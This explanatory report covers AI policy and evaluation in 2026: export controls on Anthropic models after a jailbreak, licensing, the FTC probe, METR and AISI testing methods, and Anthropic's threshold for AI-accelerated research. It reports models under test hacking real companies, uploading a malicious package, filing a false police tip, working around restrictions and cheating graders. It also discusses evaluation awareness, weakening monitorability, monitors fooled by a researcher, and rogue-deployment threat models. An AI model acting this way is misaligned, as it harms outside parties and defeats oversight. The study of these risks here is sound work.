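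The controls ended on 30 June and both models returned the next day, although Mythos 5 was at first available only to certain American organisations. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

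Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, then began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily people can learn the technique. Anthropic says the June jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about before 12 June. But the draft covers how companies should respond, and governments would still have to decide what score justifies a recall.

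### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

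Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries and identified no military use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better but leaves open whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

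US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends questions and gets answers but never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover, and it has said that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release.

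The government's best reply is probably that rivals can train their own models on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation, so selling the answers is a little like handing over the technology. The *Review* doubts this argument would succeed, because the rules on releases inside the country exempt a program's machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

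Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of Fable 5's answers about tools for cyberattacks might qualify. That supports blocking those answers, but it justifies withdrawing the whole model only if the safeguards could not reliably block them, which the two sides disputed.

The Biden administration had put model weights on the export-control list, and the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Keeping the rule would have made little difference to Mythos Preview, because the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on them would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not its customers.

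### Licensing in practice

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 at the end of June. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off the market, OpenAI announced that it would release the model first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wide release.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the fuller argument. The government sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. Companies may refuse in theory, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic.

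That last step is questionable because Anthropic's case was unusual. The company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order against it. Another company might have expected milder treatment. OpenAI had no such dispute and still delayed the release of GPT-5.6, which makes that case better evidence for Conner's view. Some on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the supposedly voluntary order had created a compulsory approval system.

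The administration says it opposes formal regulation mainly because heavy rules would slow an industry on which American growth and security depend, and because it wants the best models to reach the country's defenders quickly. There is also a practical case for waiting, because officials with wide discretion can change their test for dangerous hacking ability in a week. A law passed in April would have needed such a test, and legislators could easily have chosen a bad one, as the EU's reliance on computing power to identify risky models suggests.

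Officials can also use this power unfairly, and secrecy may keep outsiders from finding out. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary scheme in early August but refused to publish it, so the public doesn't know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give one political party an advanced model before an election, or hold back a company's model while clearing its competitor's. These abuses are hypothetical, and the Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

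There is good reason to keep the test secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it, but much less reason to hide who decides, how long the decision may take and how a company can appeal.

Critics also complain that the government issued the June order without proper testing. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the country lacks both a trusted process for evaluating these risks and a proportionate remedy for those it finds. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary. Both criticisms seem fair. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and CAISI could have tested the reported jailbreak on other models before the letter was sent. Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence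 only verbally.

The export-control law let the government stop a model within hours, which no new statute could have done. But officials had not agreed beforehand on when to use that power. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a clear and fair process. A narrower power would also have helped. If the Commerce Department could have ordered Anthropic to fix one fault within a few days, customers might never have lost the model.

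### The Federal Trade Commission

Another agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), investigated the labs under its older power to protect consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. By then, models from both companies had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

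Consumer-protection law is most useful against a lab that has misled its customers. It does not set a level of safety that a model must reach before release, and a company that promises little has fewer ways to violate it. If the FTC relies mainly on the labs' public statements, it may encourage them to publish less about their safeguards.

### What the head start bought

Anthropic's partners had about five months before attacks by people using AI rose sharply. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. In the first 16 days of October, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins that exposed data, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 7 a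 day in the spring. Officials think many involved AI, though some of the increase may have other causes.

The British centre said that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to better ones. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the methods were not new, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the centre had seen.

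Glasswing may have prevented more ambitious attacks by removing the flaws they would have relied on, or attackers may never have needed such flaws because so many organisations had left easier ones open. The evidence can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be partly true. The figure of 10,000 flaws doesn't settle the question because it counts the flaws the partners found, and a flaw is harmless only after the developer has repaired it and users have installed the repair.

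Anthropic's staged release was a good decision given what the company knew in April. The partners maintain software that billions of people use, so each repair could protect far more people than the partners' own customers. The company also acted before any law required it to. But the plan depended on Anthropic being ahead of everyone else and willing to give up sales for a while. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that by late June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand thought it was no longer possible to keep such abilities from malicious users.

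The partners were also the organisations most able to protect themselves. A small hospital with nobody to install last year's updates has no use for a model that finds unknown flaws in Linux. Trump's order did direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools within 30 days. But it provided no new money, and in July the Congressional Research Service could not tell how the government would pay for this help.

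## How AI evaluators coped in 2026

Governments and labs deciding whether to release a model rely on evaluators to find out what it can do. In 2026 evaluators struggled to keep their tests hard enough for the strongest models and to contain the models they were testing. At four labs and a British government institute, models under test acted against real companies or people outside the test.

### From receiving a model to giving a verdict

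A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network. METR's time-horizon test measures a more general skill but involves much of the same work, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Much of this work happens before there is a model to test. METR's staff write tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can mark automatically. They then pay professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it estimates the length.

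When a new model arrives, staff connect it to the tools it needs and try different set-ups on a few practice tasks, so that a poor set-up does not hide what the model can do. They then run each of the main tasks six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory this takes a day, but equipment breaks and some tasks turn out to be faulty. Staff must also look for runs in which the model cheated to pass the automatic marking. Software flags suspicious runs and several people review them. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

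METR then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the model's time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one-half. If b is 1 and the horizon is 10 hours, the model has a 20 per cent chance at a 40-hour task.

To find a model's horizon, h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. If a model completes nearly every task, its horizon could be almost any length beyond that of the longest tasks. METR ran into this problem on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

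The curve also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may represent less progress than the same growth would today.

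Finally, evaluators have to interpret the results. They usually have to look ahead, because labs keep improving models after testing. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released in November 2025, METR assessed the risk from further development over the next six months, assuming no sharp break in the trend. At a doubling time of about three and a half months, the time horizon more than triples in six months. An assessment like this needs to be renewed at least twice a year, and sooner if a model jumps ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did in hacking.

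### METR's November update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new measurements of public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research on 20 November 2026. Because hard tasks were in short supply, METR had added some that it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

The trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

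Models did much worse on tasks needing judgement. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

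METR rated newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. A model could presumably clear that bar without producing an evaluation METR would want to use.

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported a similar gap. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

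For safety, the size of this gap matters less than which skills are on each side of it. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR said that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as finding security flaws, if progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. These weaknesses offer some reassurance about models secretly working against their developers, but very little about hacking.

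### Why the strongest models are harder to measure

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Suppose an evaluator wants 20 tasks that take a person 40 hours each, and pays three experts to do every task. That is 2,400 hours of work. If the best models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, in a year it will grow by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

and the evaluator will need tasks of about 400 hours. Timing 20 of them would take 24,000 hours. Money could pay for that, but each expert would still need ten weeks to finish one task, during which the horizon would grow by more than half.

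Evaluators can estimate the times instead, but this makes the results less certain. Ajeya Cotra noted in March that METR had estimated the human times for its long tasks more often than for its short ones. Measured times can also be misleading, because METR averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR also gave its hardest tasks to its best experts, its recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

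Evaluators have more work when models can cheat, because they have to check the runs that look successful. METR found that agents had cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on long tasks. A reviewer can check a short program in minutes but has far more to read when a model has done a week's work.

Evaluators have cheaper tests for some long tasks. In MirrorCode, for example, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its code. A computer can then check whether the copy behaves like the original, however long the work would have taken a person. Nobody has an equivalent automatic check for choosing a good research direction, so experts have to mark the answers themselves. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

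### Models that suspect a test

Harder tasks do not help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested. Evaluation awareness matters most in alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently otherwise.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An evaluator who sees good behaviour in those cases cannot easily tell whether the model would have behaved the same way in ordinary use. The figure does not mean that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved any better as a result.

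Other labs' models show the same tendency. OpenAI's system card (its safety report on the model) says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

One response is to monitor models while they work. One AI model now commonly reviews another's actions and written reasoning, and blocks anything dangerous. In May 2026 AISI published a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how this monitoring might get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) then tracked the model properties that make monitoring possible. By December many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

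AISI had predicted the problem but was surprised by its timing. It noticed within seven months because its staff were already testing models before release and had decided what to measure. METR had been more optimistic in the spring, when it found that the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so reading their reasoning was likely to work.

### When tests reached real systems

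OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face in late July. METR investigated the incident and published its findings on 26 August.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which programmers download code. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blamed both the configuration error and its models, which it said had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

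Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

AISI reported its own incident in August. It had deliberately given its agents internet access during a hacking test, because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, agents went well beyond their task and used that access to take sustained action against real people. Checking the network settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but not this one.

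AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, before resuming, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and most testing could resume at the start of October. AISI had the staff to fix the problem in weeks, but the pause came just as attacks by people using AI were rising, when the results would have been especially useful.

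Some incidents took much longer to come to light. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Detecting and reporting it took two months, long enough for a lab to finish testing a model and release it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Regulators in Europe and the United States have since questioned labs about their safety incidents.

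Cutting off internet access is the safest immediate fix, but it makes tests less realistic. A model that could find its way through a real network may do worse in a small imitation of one. It may also recognise the imitation more easily, which would worsen evaluation awareness. Anthropic's four incidents also show that a model may treat a real company as part of the exercise if it assumes that everything around it is a test.

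### Staff, access and independence

AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. It was set up in November 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its government funding makes it independent of the labs, but it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants AI to bring economic growth.

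The American centre, CAISI, began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. Like AISI, it is part of a government department, the Department of Commerce. Its agreements with developers give it valuable access to their models but gave it little visible influence over the department's June order against Fable 5.

METR, a non-profit that relies on donors, can't test every model. During the summer, its results page still listed no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 was one of the two strongest models at hacking that spring. But for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

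METR got access to companies' internal models because the companies agreed to give it. The EU's AI Office can compel companies to cooperate, but its safety unit is small. None of these bodies combines AISI's size, METR's access and the AI Office's legal powers.

### Better release tests or evaluators inside the labs

More money and earlier access could fix some of the problems with testing before release. Evaluators could time more experts, hire more reviewers and build safer environments, as AISI did. If they received models a month or two before release, they would easily have time for one or two weeks of testing. METR's backlog in the summer was largely due to a shortage of capacity.

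Early testing is also useful to people outside the lab. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When an evaluator finds a dangerous skill in a closed model, defenders therefore have a few months before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

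But better tests at release don't prevent harm that a model does before then. Labs use their strongest models internally, often for months, and in the incidents of 2026 the harm happened during testing. METR (2025) had already planned to assess each company periodically instead of assessing one model at a time. After its first attempt, METR considered periodic assessment a much more promising way to address the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

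The Frontier Risk Report shows what that approach can find. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. No test of a single model at release could have supported the second conclusion, which depends on the company's security as well as on the model.

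A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought the models of the time would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. An outsider with a finished model could not have run this experiment.

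Continuous monitoring also has weaknesses, as AISI's December findings show. If models become harder to monitor, a lab that has replaced its release tests with monitoring could be left without good evidence from either. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident as separate parts of oversight. Each can catch something the others miss, so labs have little reason to replace one with another.

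Evaluators inside a lab also depend on its cooperation. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. METR had at least secured the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A government evaluator with legal access could read the whole report and check METR's reasoning without making that material public.

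Release tests are still good for finding out whether a model can do something dangerous, particularly when a computer can check the result. They can miss a skill, especially if the model deliberately does badly, but a working exploit proves that the model can write one. Tests are much less useful for learning whether a model will misuse its abilities, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. For that, evaluators need evidence from the model's ordinary work, much of which happens inside the labs before release.

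## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, and the usual way to meet it is for AI to double the speed at which the company's models improve. Five days earlier, METR had published the results of eleven weeks' work inside Anthropic. Evaluators need this kind of access to learn what happens in a lab before release. METR thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. By then, Anthropic had withdrawn its original promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

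### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a model shows a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In his main example, the "tripwire" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model may release it only in a form that reliably withholds this advice, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should not release or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

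Such a promise is attractive because people can agree to it without agreeing on when the capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing. A company also learns which safeguards it will need, so it can start hiring people to build them.

Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is harder. Evaluators can't run the definitive experiment, which would be to give novices a model and a laboratory and see whether they produce a weapon. They use substitutes instead, such as laboratory work on a harmless organism or written questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easier questions is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests show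 that a model is near the tripwire.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not shown that the model could. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had published its plans for them seven months earlier, in October 2024.

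### What counts as a doubling

A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is harder to define, because it concerns the pace of a whole company's work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. One is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

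- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

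Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' progress into one. Suppose more computing power makes training three times as effective each year, and better methods make it three times as effective again. Training then becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective in a normal year, and 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year at double speed.

The July version clarified that the threshold is not met if AI doubles the pace of progress while other factors halve it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic's reason is that the two effects might continue to cancel out. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but a lab in this position would depend heavily on AI systems for its research, and its staff might struggle to check the work. Anthropic covers part of that danger under a separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings.

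### From a promise to pause to a plan

In the first version of the policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a complete rewrite that separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

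Once the threshold for automated research is met, the company's own plan has five parts:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
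- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish reports on this work, reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert

The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal its models to cause a catastrophe, that its chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

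Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can show that the risk is contained, but Anthropic has not yet matched them. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

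On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older, lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy dropped that threshold. The work the threshold required continued, because Anthropic had already begun to report on the danger of misaligned models whether or not they crossed the threshold. But Anthropic lost an early trigger just as its models were getting close to it, and it acknowledges in the current policy that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

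### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had doubts well before the autumn about how Anthropic measured automated research. In its May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

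The autumn study was much more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to unreleased models.

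METR's central measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, since other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR offers two explanations for this. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', in which case the lower figure may be the misleading one. After weighing everything it had seen, METR settled on about twice the old rate for tasks with clear specifications, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

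A doubling meets the threshold only if AI is plausibly a large part of the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, although other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. Those factors matter because the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI, whereas METR used a 19-month average. If the fast progress of late 2025 owed little to AI and lasted long enough to count as the baseline, progress would have to be faster than METR measured to count as a doubling.

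Outsiders can't check the guess of 80 per cent, because Anthropic's extensive redactions removed the reasons for it. They also removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether research will keep accelerating. METR saw nothing obvious that would stop further acceleration in the coming year. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, since METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

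According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected the result, which is one reason to take it seriously. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The surprise was partly due to secrecy. From public models alone, people could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including Anthropic's newer internal models made that argument hard to maintain.

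### How fast the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. Cotra also explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' output.

The figures from Anthropic's policy make the argument easier to follow. A normal year's progress is 9 times, of which computing power provides 3. If AI improves only the methods, a year at double speed needs methods that provide

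81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3³

instead of 3, so methods have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three, since the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour grows, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

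The agreement between ten and 12 deserves limited weight because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, the model behind it is deliberately simple, and METR's earlier research found that people have trouble answering surveys about AI speed-ups accurately.

In February the policy referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic chose the pace of progress. It described the change as a clarification, but on Cotra's figures, AI would now have to make researchers at least four times as productive to reach the threshold, instead of twice. The pace of progress is closer to the actual danger, but productivity would have given an earlier warning.

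### From July's models to the November filing

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July. Its public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

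METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed a prospectus in October and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) on 2 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions.

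| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's or METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Speed-up of less than 2 |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice an acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It has missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's two reports | Progress at about twice the old rate, and July's models had plausibly crossed the threshold |
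| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The last two positions are compatible because the judgement on Mythos 5.2 was about one model, while Anthropic based its determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

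Using expectations was sensible because benchmark scores show how quickly research was going when the company built the models, so a lab that waits for them will always find out late. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to say so. In that time, research at double speed would make nearly eight months of progress at the old rate. But expectations are harder than benchmark scores for outsiders to test. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report, and the filing does not identify the models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date.

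Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The public learned from a paragraph in a share prospectus that Anthropic had met its threshold for recursive self-improvement. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may have encouraged Anthropic to keep the paragraph up to date.

The determination probably does not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Its promise to wait while it is ahead applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and OpenAI's published data suggest that OpenAI is speeding up too. Its other promise applies only if all close competitors have strong safety measures, which is hard to argue after a year in which several labs' models broke into real companies' systems. The determination may not trigger compulsory outside review either. Anthropic must arrange that review when a heavily redacted risk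 report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold, and so far the company has said only that its overall progress does. It says it is still evaluating the implications.

### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Anthropic did take some steps that its policy did not require. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes principles for a law and describes what Anthropic is doing voluntarily in the meantime. These steps include a 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The proposed law would require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, for a model much stronger than its predecessors. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky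 training.

A waiting period slows research by less than its own length, because the old model can still help. Suppose the next model needs 180 days of work with the old model's help, and the new model would make that work 1.5 times as fast. Researchers who can use the new model at once finish in 120 days. If they have to wait 60 days, they do 60 days' work at the old speed and the remaining 120 days' work in 80, and finish in 140. The 60-day wait costs 20 days. In general, a wait of w days costs

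w × (1 − 1/s)

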